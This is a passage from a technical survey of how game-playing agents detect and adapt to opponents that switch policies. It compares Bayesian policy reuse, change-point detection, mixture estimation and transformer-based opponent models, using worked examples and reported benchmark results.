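In the two-move example, an agent could use a hazard rate of 0.2 around the time a switch is due and 0.001 otherwise. When a switch is due, one right move brings a strong belief in A below a half, so the agent detects the switch after 1.25 steps on average, compared with 2.8 steps at a constant rate of 0.05. At other times, the belief falls below a half only after five right moves in a row, so false alarms are rare.

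If the agent assumes the wrong period and the opponent switches when the hazard rate is still 0.001, the delay is about eight steps, five more than with the constant rate, and the agent loses another 100 points. A correct schedule shortens the delay by only a step and a half per switch, so avoiding false alarms between switches accounts for much of its benefit.

A rigid schedule is far riskier. Suppose the agent is certain that the opponent switches exactly every 20 steps. If it is right, it can change its response without delay. If the true period is 21 steps, the agent is one step early at the first switch, two at the second and ten at the tenth. In the long run it is wrong half of the time and earns nothing on average, because its model gives it no way to correct the timing. Even a small hazard rate at every step would let the agent use the opponent's moves to correct it.

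#### Bayes-Pepper

Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers developed Bayes-Pepper for an agent that plays a series of games against different opponents without being told who they are. The algorithm combines Pepper, which learns how to act in repeated Markov games, with a belief over possible opponents. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* treats Bayes-Pepper and BPR+ as functionally equivalent in its experiments.

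A companion paper describes how the agent can model the switching frequency. Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers (2017), in *Learning against sequential opponents in repeated stochastic games*, have the agent update its belief after every action within a game. When the game ends, the agent mixes that belief with its prior:

$$\beta_{k+1}(h) = P(s \mid n)\,\beta_k(h) + \big(1 - P(s \mid n)\big)\,P(h)$$

Here $h$ is a possible opponent, $k$ counts the games and $n$ is the number of games since the last switch. The paper defines $P(s \mid n)$ as the probability of a switch, but the formula uses it to weight the old belief. An agent that followed the formula as written would forget the opponent when a switch was unlikely and trust its old belief when a switch was likely. The two weights need to be swapped, and the swapped version matches the behaviour in the experiment.

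In that experiment, the agent and its opponent moved around a small grid with one goal worth 10 points and another worth 5. A friendly opponent let the agent reach the better goal, and a hostile one blocked the way. The two opponents alternated every ten games. The agent modelled the switching time as a normal distribution with a mean of 10 games and a standard deviation of 1, so the chance of a switch rose from about 5% after eight games to 57% after ten. Its belief that it was facing the friendly opponent stayed high for eight games, dipped slightly in the ninth and shifted to the hostile opponent after the switch.

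After about 100 games of learning, this agent earned rewards at about the same rate as an agent that always played the best response. Plain Pepper, which used a single model for both opponents, mostly chose the 5-point goal. That is the safe response in this game, but it meant Pepper missed the better goal when the opponent was friendly.

The agent received the correct period in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse it would do with a wrong one. Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers left the effect of different priors to future work. The rule also relies on a correct count of the games since the last switch, so missing one switch would make its prediction of the next one inaccurate. A semi-Markov belief avoids this by keeping several possible counts at once.

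An agent that doesn't know the switching period can estimate it from the gaps between its alarms. The detection delay roughly cancels out because it postpones the alarms at both ends of a gap. But a false alarm splits one interval into two short ones, and a missed switch joins two intervals into a long one. The agent should therefore start with a nearly flat hazard rate and sharpen it only after several gaps of similar length.

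### What each measure of adaptation hides

Researchers use at least four measures of how well an agent copes with switches:

- the detection delay;
- the share of steps on which the agent's estimate names the right policy;
- the post-switch regret, or the reward lost in a window after each switch;
- the total reward, compared with that of an informed agent.

These measures can rank the same agents differently. The table applies them to two of the CUSUM agents and to an agent that always plays the safe response, with a switch every 50 steps:

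| Agent | Delay | Steps correctly identified | Regret in the first 20 steps | Payoff per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at a lead of 2 | 2.6 | 88% | 73 | 7.5 |
| Alarm at a lead of 5 | 7.4 | 85% | 147 | 7.0 |
| Always safe | none | none | 120 | 4.0 |
| Informed agent | 0 | 100% | 0 | 10.0 |

The delay leaves out false alarms. Judged by delay, the first agent is almost three times as good as the second, but its payoff is only slightly higher. An average delay can also be misleading if it covers only the switches the agent detected, because a detector that misses all the difficult switches will look fast.

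The share of steps on which the agent correctly identifies the opponent's policy depends heavily on the switching interval. An agent that takes eight steps to detect each switch and raises no false alarms is correct on 60% of steps if the opponent switches every 20 steps, and on 96% if it switches every 200. This measure also counts every mistake equally, even when the agent confuses two policies that have the same best response.

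Post-switch regret measures the reward lost to mistakes, but it depends on the length of the window. Over the first 20 steps, always playing safe has lower regret than the slower tracker, although it gets much less reward over the whole interval. A window longer than the interval also includes regret from after the next switch.

Total reward includes everything that matters for the task, but it doesn't show whether an agent lost reward through slow detection, false alarms or poor responses. The informed agent's performance isn't always an upper limit, since in RAPID's maze game the agent that knew its teammate's target was often slower than RAPID.

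#### PACE and the drop after a switch

Studies also often compare an agent's score with switching partners to its score with fixed ones. In the cooking game, for example, PACE's success rate was 55.3% with fixed partners and 43.5% when they changed halfway through ten episodes. Each partner handles only the ingredients of its preferred recipe, and a wall hides part of the kitchen, so the agent has to look for clues about its partner. During training, PACE earns an extra reward for behaviour that reveals which partner it has.

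If PACE did as well in the first five episodes as it does with fixed partners, its success rate in the last five was about 32%. On that assumption, the switch led to about 1.2 fewer successes in those last five episodes. If false alarms from PACE's reward-based detector lowered its success in the first five, the switch caused a smaller loss. The test doesn't give a detection delay that would separate the effect of false alarms from that of the switch.

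Two less adaptive agents did slightly better with changing partners than with fixed ones, going from 11.1% to 12.0% and from 9.9% to 11.6%. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* describes their policies as unresponsive to the partner. An agent that ignores its partner loses nothing when the partner changes, so a small drop in performance indicates good adaptation only if the agent did well with fixed partners.

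### Better predictions and lower payoffs

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good payoff after a switch. In the twelve-game benchmark of *Epistemic Social Learning*, the method with the best predictions had the highest post-switch regret of the four main methods.

The paper's own learner, ESL, keeps three "prototypes", each a set of probabilities for the opponent's three moves, and a belief over them. It adjusts the prototypes after every two observations. The switch-aware filter also has three prototypes, and assumes a hazard rate of 0.05, but never changes its prototypes. Regret here is the sum of the payoffs lost in the 100 rounds after each switch, compared with the best reply to the opponent's actual probabilities:

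| Method | Post-switch regret |
|---|---|
| ESL | 163.0 |
| Online EM, which also learns its prototypes | 187.1 |
| Fixed prototypes with plain Bayesian updating | 203.6 |
| Fixed prototypes with the switch-aware filter | 207.8 |

The filter's prototypes were random and unrelated to the opponents' actual policies, so this comparison does not test tracking with correct prototypes. In another test, ESL and both fixed-prototype methods started from the same random set. ESL's regret was still about 49 points lower than the filter's. The filter and plain updating differed by only 0.24, so allowing for switches evidently did not help when the models were wrong.

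The filter could even do harm when observations were missing. When the agent saw only 40% of the opponent's moves, the filter's regret rose from 207.8 to 236.1, while regret under plain updating hardly changed. The filter keeps moving its belief back towards even odds when no new evidence arrives.

The regret figures also include losses that have little to do with adaptation. All four methods choose their moves partly at random, giving each move a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, where $u$ is its expected payoff. The main test set $\lambda$ to 2, and a separate test raised it to 10, which makes the choice less random. ESL's predictions were the same in both tests, but its regret fell from 158.4 to 80.9, a larger change than the gap between ESL and the filter.

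This randomness may help explain why the filter predicted well but earned little. A forecast that spreads its probability over several moves avoids large prediction errors. It also makes the expected payoffs more alike, so an agent that chooses this way plays more randomly.

In the benchmark, an opponent switches policy about every 67 rounds on average, counting both scheduled and random switches. After a switch, the opponent starts with equal probabilities for all three moves and takes 80 rounds to settle into its new policy. Only about a third of the policies last that long, so the opponents spend most of their time in transition. The 100-round windows cover about three quarters of all rounds, and the agent meets only one of its three opponents per round. The benchmark therefore tests general performance against changing opponents more than performance in the first few steps after an abrupt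 switch.

Another experiment in the paper shows why an agent's payoff can differ from how well it identifies its opponent. The experiment changed the opponents' move probabilities by a small, medium or large amount in 36 conditions. The best reply changed in 5 of them after a small shift, 10 after a medium one and 26 after a large one. In the remaining conditions, an agent could miss the change and still choose the best reply.

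### What a known bank saves

An agent with a bank of known policies only has to identify which one the opponent has switched to, and the number of steps this takes doesn't grow with the interval between switches. Without a bank, the agent has to learn each policy from scratch. DiGiovanni and Tewari analyse this harder problem for a "piecewise stationary" opponent, which keeps each policy for a while and then switches.

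The TSMG algorithm divides play into epochs. At the start of each epoch, it draws a possible opponent policy from its current belief and plays the best response to it, a technique called Thompson sampling. It then compares how often the opponent chose each action in each state between the last two epochs. If the frequencies differ by more than a threshold, it restarts learning from its original belief.

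Regret here is the reward lost compared with an agent that knows every policy and every switching time. For a game of $N$ steps in which the opponent uses $m$ policies in succession, TSMG's expected regret in the worst case is at most of order

$$m + \sqrt{m N \log(N \log N)}$$

No algorithm can in general achieve regret below order $\sqrt{mN}$. Against a single unchanging policy, regret is known to grow at least with the square root of the number of steps, so $m$ phases of $N/m$ steps each give $m\sqrt{N/m} = \sqrt{mN}$.

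Since the average interval is $T = N/m$, the loss per step shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ when the agent has to learn, and in proportion to $1/T$ when it has a known bank and a fixed delay. If the interval becomes eight times as long, the loss falls to about a third with learning and to an eighth with a known bank. An older algorithm that restarts on a fixed timetable has a guaranteed bound on its loss that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt[3]{T}$, so the same change only halves that bound.

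TSMG's guarantee holds only if each opponent policy lasts long enough for the agent to learn it and successive policies differ clearly. The threshold must also fall in a range that depends on properties of the game the agent doesn't know but can estimate.

DiGiovanni and Tewari tested TSMG in games of 100,000 steps, with six phases of about 16,700 steps each. Epochs lasted 2,500 steps, so even a detector working as intended could take up to 5,000 steps to respond. In a grid game, TSMG had less than half the regret of a version without change detection. It also did much better than that version in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Bach-or-Stravinsky, a coordination game, TSMG's regret grew almost in proportion to time, faster than the theory predicts, but was still lower than that of the version without change detection.

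### Tests that vary the interval

Testing the $D/T$ relationship in practice requires varying the switching interval while keeping everything else the same. Few researchers have done this, and those who have mostly switched the opponent between episodes.

The best data come from Wang, Fu and colleagues' comparison of Bayes-Lab, Deep BPR+ and BPR+ at switch cycles of 4, 8, 10 and 12. Each method's reward rises almost linearly with cycle length. $D/T$ predicts this if the figures are totals over a fixed number of cycles, since each cycle then brings a fixed loss and a gain proportional to its length. The lines cross zero at a cycle length of about 3.7 for Bayes-Lab, 4.4 for Deep BPR+ and 5.4 for BPR+. On this reading, the better methods get more reward at short intervals mainly because they lose less reward at each switch.

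In *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the opponent switched policy every 2, 5, 10 or 20 episodes, or after a number drawn at random from these four. The agent, OMIS, uses a neural network that adapts to the history of play and then searches a few steps ahead. In a pursuit game, a food-gathering game and a cooking game, OMIS's average return generally rose slightly as the intervals lengthened.

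The small effect is a good sign for OMIS, although an opponent that switches every two episodes still keeps the same policy throughout each episode. OMIS uses both earlier episodes and the current one, and Jing and colleagues found that the earlier episodes contributed more to its performance. A switch within an episode would make the evidence from those earlier episodes out of date.

Jing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-context Learning*, tested a related agent called TAO. In their main tests, the opponent switched policy every 50 episodes over 2,500 episodes. In a soccer game against a mixture of familiar and new opponents, TAO averaged 0.43 points, compared with 0.33 for the best competing method. Because the interval was fixed, these results don't show how TAO's performance depends on it. With 50 episodes per policy, an agent that needs two or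 three episodes to adapt would lose very little.

*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) varied the interval between opponent switches from 50 to 200 episodes in one game and from 100 to 500 in another. The agent estimated how cooperative its opponent was and adjusted its behaviour to match. Detection was less accurate when the opponent switched often, because the agent needed several episodes to notice a change and the opponent could switch again before the agent had adjusted.

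The paper's text gives the switching intervals in episodes, but the caption for the second game gives the interval as 300 steps. In that game the agent moves its estimate only 2% of the way towards each new reading, so it would take about 34 steps to get halfway to a new value and 114 to get nine tenths of the way. That is a serious delay if the opponent switches every 300 steps, but it would hardly matter if the interval is 300 episodes.

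The next table sets these tests beside others covered earlier. A dash means that the main results give no delay.

| Method and test | Interval | Switch within an episode? | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR+, prisoner's dilemma | 50 rounds | No, between rounds | 3 rounds for Tit-for-Tat to Bully | 2.23 per round; informed agent 2.33 |
| MDP-CL with exploration, prisoner's dilemma | 50 or 100 rounds on average | No, between rounds | — | 1.94 or 2.05 per round; informed agent 2.32 or 2.33 |
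| DriftER, energy market | One switch after 100 hours | Yes, in a continuing market | 33.2 hours | Profit of 253.0 |
| RAPID, maze with random switches | About 7 to 10 steps | Yes | 2.8 to 11.7 actions | Mixed finishing times |
| OPS-DeMo, predator game | 100 steps | Sometimes | — | 89.97 per episode |
| PACE, cooking | 5 episodes | No | — | 43.5% success |
| ESL, twelve small games | About 67 rounds | No, between rounds | — | Regret of 163.0 |
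| OMIS, three games | 2 to 20 episodes | No | — | Slightly higher return at longer intervals |
| TAO, soccer | 50 episodes | No | — | 0.43 per game |
| TSMG, four games | About 16,700 steps | Yes, in a continuing game | Up to 5,000 steps if detection works as intended | Less regret than without detection |

RAPID's maze is the only test in the table with repeated switches a few steps apart and a measured delay. The delays were often as long as the intervals between switches. In the two-move example, an agent with delays that long would do better to play safe, but the maze experiment had no safe strategy for comparison.

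## Opponents outside the bank and opponents that react

The methods so far assume that the opponent's policy is in the bank and that the opponent does not react to what the agent does. A real opponent may play a policy outside the bank, or it may watch the agent and adjust.

### A confident belief in the wrong policy

An agent's beliefs over a bank of policies add up to one, so it has to divide its confidence among the policies it knows even if none of them is right. If the opponent never changes its policy, plain Bayesian updating settles on the known policy that diverges least from the opponent's actual behaviour.

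Suppose a new opponent in the two-move example moves left with probability 0.6. After 20 steps, with 12 left moves and 8 right ones, the odds on policy A are 256 to 1, so the agent plays the response to A. If the agent wins 16⅔ points when its response matches the opponent's move and loses 16⅔ when it doesn't, it expects 10 points per step but earns an average of 3⅓, less than the 4 points of the safe response. Further observation makes the agent more confident that it is facing A.

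The forward filter never becomes that certain, but it treats the extra right moves as evidence of switches. At a hazard rate of 0.05, two right moves in a row lower a strong belief in A to below one half. Such pairs occur about every 9 steps against this opponent and about every 30 steps under A. Seeing apparent switches about three times as often as the bank predicts suggests that the opponent's policy is not in the bank.

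### Mixtures of known policies

This opponent could be using only A and B. If it picks A with probability ⅔ and B with probability ⅓ before every move, it moves left 60% of the time. The belief still converges on A alone, even though both policies are in the bank.

Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, address this failure in games with hidden information, such as poker. A standard posterior assumes that one policy produced all the plays, so it multiplies each policy's likelihoods across every play. Their method, Strategy Library Mixture Estimation (SLME), gives each policy $\tau$ a weight $w(\tau)$ and looks for the weights that maximise

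$$\prod_t \sum_\tau w(\tau)\, P_t(\tau)$$

where $P_t(\tau)$ is the likelihood of play $t$ under $\tau$. Because the sum is inside the product, a different policy can explain each play. To find the weights, SLME starts with equal ones, works out how probable it is that each policy produced each play, averages those probabilities to get new weights, and repeats. Against the 60% opponent, the weight on A goes from 0.50 to 0.56 to 0.60 and eventually reaches 0.67. An agent with those weights would see that the safe response is best.

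An opponent that draws a new policy before every play, independently of its last choice, is also a switching opponent. SLME learns how often the opponent uses each policy, which is useful when the opponent switches too fast for the agent to track.

Nguyen and colleagues tested SLME on Leduc poker and two versions of the negotiation game Deal or No Deal, with libraries of 48 and 60 strategies. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is a perfect response and 1 is the result of assuming the opponent plays at random. The number of plays depended on how many decision points the opponent could face, which is 468 in Leduc.

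When the opponent used a single library strategy, the standard posterior's regret fell below 0.07 with only one play per 100 decision points, or about five plays of Leduc. Against mixtures, its regret stayed between 0.07 and 0.15 however many plays were observed, while SLME's fell below 0.01 with one play per decision point. So settling on one strategy does increase the standard posterior's regret against mixtures, but not by much in these games.

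Both library methods did much worse against opponents that no mixture could represent, performing about as well as assuming random play, or worse. Nguyen and colleagues also built OISR, a method that needs no library and estimates the opponent's action probabilities directly. With 100 plays per decision point, its regret fell to between 0.02 and 0.06, but in Leduc that takes 46,800 plays against an opponent that never changes. The unrepresentable opponents were an extreme case, because Nguyen and colleagues drew these opponents' action probabilities at random at every decision point. A person with an unfamiliar style would probably play more like the policies in the library.

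The agent's own play limits what it can learn about an opponent outside the bank. Ganzfried warns in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) that always playing the best response to the current model may not produce the observations needed to correct that model. But exploring can increase regret. Over 4,680 plays of Leduc, OISR's average regret against unrepresentable opponents was 0.49 when it always played its best response and 1.4 when it mixed in 10% random play.

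### Testing whether any policy fits

A posterior can't show that the whole bank is wrong, because it only compares the candidates with one another. Albrecht and Stone write in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) that it measures relative likelihood, not absolute truth. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* likewise explains that a belief pointing to one hypothesised "type" doesn't show that the opponent is of that type.

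One remedy is to add a "none of these" hypothesis to the bank, which in its simplest version gives every action the same probability. Against the 60% opponent, this hypothesis predicts better than A by about 0.08 nats per step, so its probability rises from even odds with A to 95% in about 35 steps. If the opponent really follows A, then A predicts better by 0.19 nats per step. The uniform hypothesis doesn't detect every opponent outside the bank, because A still predicts better than it does if the opponent moves left more than 66% of the time. Missing those opponents does little harm here, because the response to A beats the safe response against any opponent that moves left more than 62% of the time.

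Another remedy is a test of absolute fit. The method in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019) generates actions that a hypothesised policy might have produced in the same situations and compares them with the opponent's actions. It gives a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the hypothesis were true. In the example above, A would produce 12 or fewer left moves in 20 steps only 3% of the time, so the moves that make the agent 99.6% sure of A are also evidence that A is wrong.

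Such a test can fail when the opponent switches policies. If the opponent follows A for ten steps and B for the next ten, it makes about ten left moves. Under either policy alone, a result at least that unlikely would occur less than 1% of the time, so the test would reject both, even though the opponent used only policies in the bank. The agent should therefore test only the moves since the last estimated change point. If it repeats the test at every step, it also needs a stricter limit than 5%, because even the correct policy will eventually produce an unlikely run of moves.

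Once the agent has rejected the whole bank, it can fall back on its safe response while it learns a better one.

### Growing the bank

Bayes-ToMoP, the method in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, adds new policies during play, as BPR+ does. It tracks its win rate over a fixed number of recent episodes and assumes the opponent is using an unknown policy if the rate falls below a threshold. The threshold must not exceed the win rate of the agent's best response against its toughest known opponent, or the agent would mistake that opponent for a new one.

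The agent then learns a response by reinforcement learning and trains a network to imitate the opponent. It plays the two against each other in simulation to estimate the returns, then adds the response to its bank of responses and the network to its bank of opponent models. As with DriftER, this works only if the opponent keeps its policy while the agent learns.

In the experiments, the opponent switched to an unfamiliar policy at episode 200. Bayes-ToMoP and BPR+ both detected the change quickly and eventually learned the best response, while Bayes-Pepper, which can't extend its bank, failed. Deep BPR+ learned faster than the other deep methods because it transferred knowledge from its existing responses.

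Each policy added to the bank requires more performance models and can make opponents harder to identify. Bayesian policy reuse needs a performance model for each response against each opponent policy, so going from 20 policies to 21, each with its own response, adds 41 pairings. The new policy may also resemble an old one. If the agent adds the 60% policy to the two-move bank, the new policy's divergence from A is only 0.09 nats per step, compared with 0.83 between A and B, so telling it apart from A takes about nine times as long as telling A from B. With a switch every 20 steps, the agent would rarely identify the new policy in time, and would gain only ⅔ of a point per step when it did. A new policy is worth storing when the existing responses do badly against it, which is roughly what a win-rate threshold checks.

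### Opponents that track beliefs too

An opponent may also infer the agent's policy and respond to it, using the same kind of algorithm as the agent. If both use Bayesian policy reuse, each keeps responding to the policy the other used last. Bayes-ToMoP tries to anticipate the opponent's next policy by reasoning about what the opponent believes, which psychologists call theory of mind.

It keeps two beliefs. The zero-order belief $\beta^{(0)}$ is the usual one about the opponent's policy. The first-order belief is the agent's estimate of what the opponent believes about the agent's own policy. From this the agent predicts the policy $\hat{\jmath}$ that the opponent will choose, and it combines the prediction with its ordinary belief:

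$$I(j) = (1 - c)\,\beta^{(0)}(j) + c\,\mathbf{1}[j = \hat{\jmath}\,]$$

The last factor is 1 for the predicted policy and 0 for all others. The confidence $c$ rises when the agent's recent win rate improves and falls when it declines. If the win rate drops to a threshold, the agent can stop using the prediction, which is appropriate against an opponent that doesn't reason about others.

The test games were soccer, with six opponent policies, and a chase called thieves and hunters, with 24, both on seven-by-seven grids. One opponent used Bayesian policy reuse, one switched at random between fixed policies, and one alternated between these two behaviours. The table gives win rates in soccer:

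| Agent | Belief-tracking opponent | Randomly switching opponent | Alternating opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian policy reuse | 49.8% | 99.4% | 66.3% |
| DRON | 74.8% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| Deep BPR+ | 71.6% | 99.5% | 78.9% |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |

Reasoning about the opponent's beliefs lowered the agent's performance by about one percentage point against the simple switching opponent, because the agent needs time to detect that this opponent isn't reasoning about it. But with this reasoning, the agent won almost every game against the belief-tracking opponent.

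However, Bayes-ToMoP is built to predict exactly that opponent, including its rule for choosing a policy. When two Bayes-ToMoP agents played each other, neither gained an advantage. The method wins by reasoning one level deeper than its opponent, so it offers no protection against an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does.

### Why a predictable rule can be exploited

Every detector and filter in the earlier sections is deterministic, so the same observations always produce the same belief. If the agent also chooses its response by a fixed rule, an opponent that knows the rule and sees the same history can predict what the agent will do next.

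In the two-move example, suppose the agent always responds to the likelier policy. A rival that wants the agent to lose moves right whenever the agent is about to play its response to A, and left whenever the agent is about to play its response to B. The agent then loses 16⅔ points on every step. A better hazard rate or threshold can't help, because the rival can still compute which response the agent will choose.

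An agent can limit its losses by choosing its response with a random draw that the rival can't see. If it tosses a coin between the two specialised responses, it averages zero whatever the rival does. If it samples from the forward filter's belief and the rival always moves against the likelier response, it loses about 5 points per step at a hazard rate of 0.05. The safe response earns 4 points per step against any rival, so against this one the agent should stop tracking and play the safe response.

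### An opponent that repairs its weaknesses

Most opponents don't know the agent's algorithm, but they may still notice what keeps beating them. In *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, Lyu and Xu (2026) study a player who tests a strategy in practice games and must decide when it is reliable enough to use in the next game, while the opponent also learns from each practice game.

Their example is a game with a pile of eight stones. Players take turns removing one or two stones, and whoever takes the last one wins. The opponent opens by taking two, and the player replies by taking one or two. Each reply leads to a position where the opponent may make a losing move, but the opponent becomes less likely to make it each time that position comes up. If the chance of the mistake starts at 80% and falls by 2% of its current value each time, the player can expect to win about 66% of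 the first 20 games but has only a 53% chance of winning the 21st.

More data can't fully solve this, because the opponent can respond to the last observation before the next game begins. Lyu and Xu prove that any rule that decides when to stop using only the wins and losses must fail. The opponent sees the same results, so it can tell when the player will stop and can repair its weakness just before the next game. A rule that guards against this must almost never select a strategy, even if the opponent never adapts. Randomizing whether to accept the strategy doesn't help, because the opponent still knows when the decision will come, so the player has to keep the timing secret.

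The SPAR rule adds up evidence that the strategy still wins often enough, and each game can add at most $\varepsilon$, the permitted error rate. It accepts the strategy when the total passes a secret threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1. Because each game adds so little, an opponent that picks one moment for its repair is unlikely to pick the right one.

This protection requires many more games. Up to a constant factor, the number needed is

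$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\varepsilon\,\Delta^2}$$

where $q$ is the required chance of winning and $\Delta$ is the margin by which the strategy exceeds it. For an opponent that never changes, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ would replace $1/\varepsilon$. Making errors ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as many games, whereas CUSUM's delay in the two-move example grows by fewer than three steps. The margin must also last that long, and if the opponent repairs the weakness sooner, no rule can meet both requirements.

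Lyu and Xu also replayed recorded rock-paper-scissors matches between 21 people and a bot. After each round, a player can stick with the same move, change to the one that would defeat it, or change to the one it would defeat. The bot counts how often its opponent does each of these and then counters the most frequent choice. These three habits were the strategies tested, so each use of a strategy made it easier for the bot to beat. With a target of a 55% chance of winning and up to 80 rounds, the full method, which screens the three strategies before applying SPAR, selected correctly in 8.8% of replays, compared with 4.8% for an ordinary likelihood-ratio test. With up to 200 rounds, the rates fell to 1.6% and zero because the longer screening gave the bot more time to learn.

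For an agent with a response bank, the payoffs recorded before play can therefore go out of date even while the opponent appears to follow the same policy. Lyu and Xu's results cover a single selection for one further game, not how to rotate responses over a long match. However, their model allows a strategy to recover while the player is using others, which suggests that rotation could sometimes help.

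### Modelling how the opponent learns

If an opponent keeps learning, the agent can try to predict how it will learn. Davies and colleagues argue that competing agents have a reason to adapt continually, so assuming that they stay fixed or switch between fixed policies is unrealistic. Their method, LeMOL, assumes that the opponent updates its policy once per episode. It uses three recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step. The first summarises each finished episode, the second uses these summaries to update a running description of the opponent, and the third follows the current episode. Together they predict the opponent's next action.

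The networks train on complete records of opponents learning from scratch, so LeMOL can recognise how such an opponent tends to develop. In the game Keep-Away, a defender tries to keep an attacker from its goal without knowing which of two landmarks is the goal. Over 15 runs, LeMOL predicted the attacker's actions more accurately and steadily than a version that didn't model the opponent's learning, and the better predictions led to better play.

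The experiment covered only one small game and attackers that used one learning algorithm. An opponent that learned differently would be outside LeMOL's training, just as a new policy is outside a bank.

### Adapting without an explicit bank

TAO, OMIS and StratFormer replace the belief and the selection rule with a transformer that takes recent play as input and outputs an action. The transformer's weights stay fixed during play, so the agent adapts only because its input changes.

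#### How the three methods work

TAO first trains a transformer encoder to turn records of an opponent's play into lists of numbers. The training places records of the same policy close together and records of different policies far apart, and it also makes the encoder's output useful to another network that imitates the opponent. A second transformer then learns to use its own history and the encoded play to choose good responses. During a match, the encoded play comes from fragments of the opponent's most recent episodes.

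OMIS trains a single transformer on games against ten opponent policies, each paired with its best response. The network outputs the agent's action, a prediction of the opponent's action and an estimate of the return. Before each real move, OMIS uses these outputs to simulate a few steps after every legal action. It takes the action with the highest estimated return if that estimate is large enough to trust, and otherwise takes the action the network first chose. The search requires the rules of the game, but a version that learned them from data lost only part of the benefit.

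*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) applies a similar idea to Leduc poker. Its network takes as input up to about 375 hands of play, along with running rates at which the opponent folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation. In the first phase of training, it learns to predict opponents while the agent plays an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average. In the second, it learns to depart from equilibrium, and it departs further against opponents with larger weaknesses.

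#### The link to Bayesian inference

Jing and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, TAO behaves like posterior sampling, another name for the Thompson sampling that TSMG uses. They prove the same for OMIS without its search. The reason is that the network trains on best responses to many opponents without being told which opponent it faces. Its most accurate prediction is then the average

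$$\pi(a \mid s, D) = \sum_k P(k \mid D)\,\pi_k^*(a \mid s)$$

where $D$ is the recent play, $k$ runs over the training opponents and $\pi_k^*$ is the best response to opponent $k$. The weights $P(k \mid D)$ are a Bayesian belief, although the network never displays them.

The proofs assume that the network fits its training data perfectly and that the states in those data don't depend on the opponent's policy. The second assumption fails in most games, because an opponent's policy affects where the opponent goes. Even where the result holds, this average is the mixing rule that did worst in the two-move example. OMIS's search can correct this, because it compares the values of actions. Caen and colleagues make no formal Bayesian claim for StratFormer.

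Removing the explicit bank doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar opponents either. In theory, Jing and colleagues show, OMIS without search treats a new opponent as the training policy with the smallest divergence from it, just as a misspecified belief does. In practice, its predictions of the opponent's actions were less accurate for new opponents:

| Game | Familiar opponents | New opponents |
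|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 60.4% | 46.4% |
| Food gathering | 63.1% | 56.3% |
| Cooking | 79.8% | 64.4% |

Two of these three drops are 14 points or more, though Jing and colleagues call them insignificant. OMIS still earned more than the competing methods against every mix of familiar and new opponents. TAO also handled new opponents well, averaging 0.55 points against them in soccer, compared with 0.47 for the best competing method. A network can combine what it has learned about several opponents, which may work better than choosing a response to only the most similar one.

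StratFormer's results are more uneven. Against 12 opponents that it hadn't met in training, it earned an average of 0.106 big blinds (the unit of betting) per hand more than equilibrium play. About two thirds of the total gain came from one very aggressive opponent, and the average without it is 0.041. Against a moderate "over-caller", which rarely folds, StratFormer earned 0.171 less per hand than equilibrium play, probably because it bluffed too much. Caen and colleagues conclude that an accurate model of the opponent is not enough if the agent can't use it well.

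#### What a readable belief offers

With an explicit belief, a designer can see the probability assigned to each policy and use it to decide when the agent should play safe. The designer can also change the hazard rate or add a policy without retraining everything. TAO and OMIS offer much less to inspect. Jing and colleagues show that both networks attend to different parts of the record for different opponents, so the networks distinguish between opponents, but the attention patterns don't show how certain the identification is. The opponent predictions in OMIS and StratFormer are more useful, because comparing them with the opponent's actual moves would provide a test of fit like the one for a bank.

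Sudden switches may also be harder for these networks than the Bayesian comparison suggests. In training, each set of opponent records given to TAO or OMIS comes from a single policy. Just after a switch, the input contains episodes from two policies, a combination that is absent from training and that the proofs don't cover. StratFormer's running rates are calculated over all hands since the first, so after 300 hands of one style, they would take another 300 to move halfway to a new one. The network also receives individual recent hands and might learn to rely on those, but Caen and colleagues leave opponents that change style during a match to future work. An obvious next step would be to train all three on records that contain switches.
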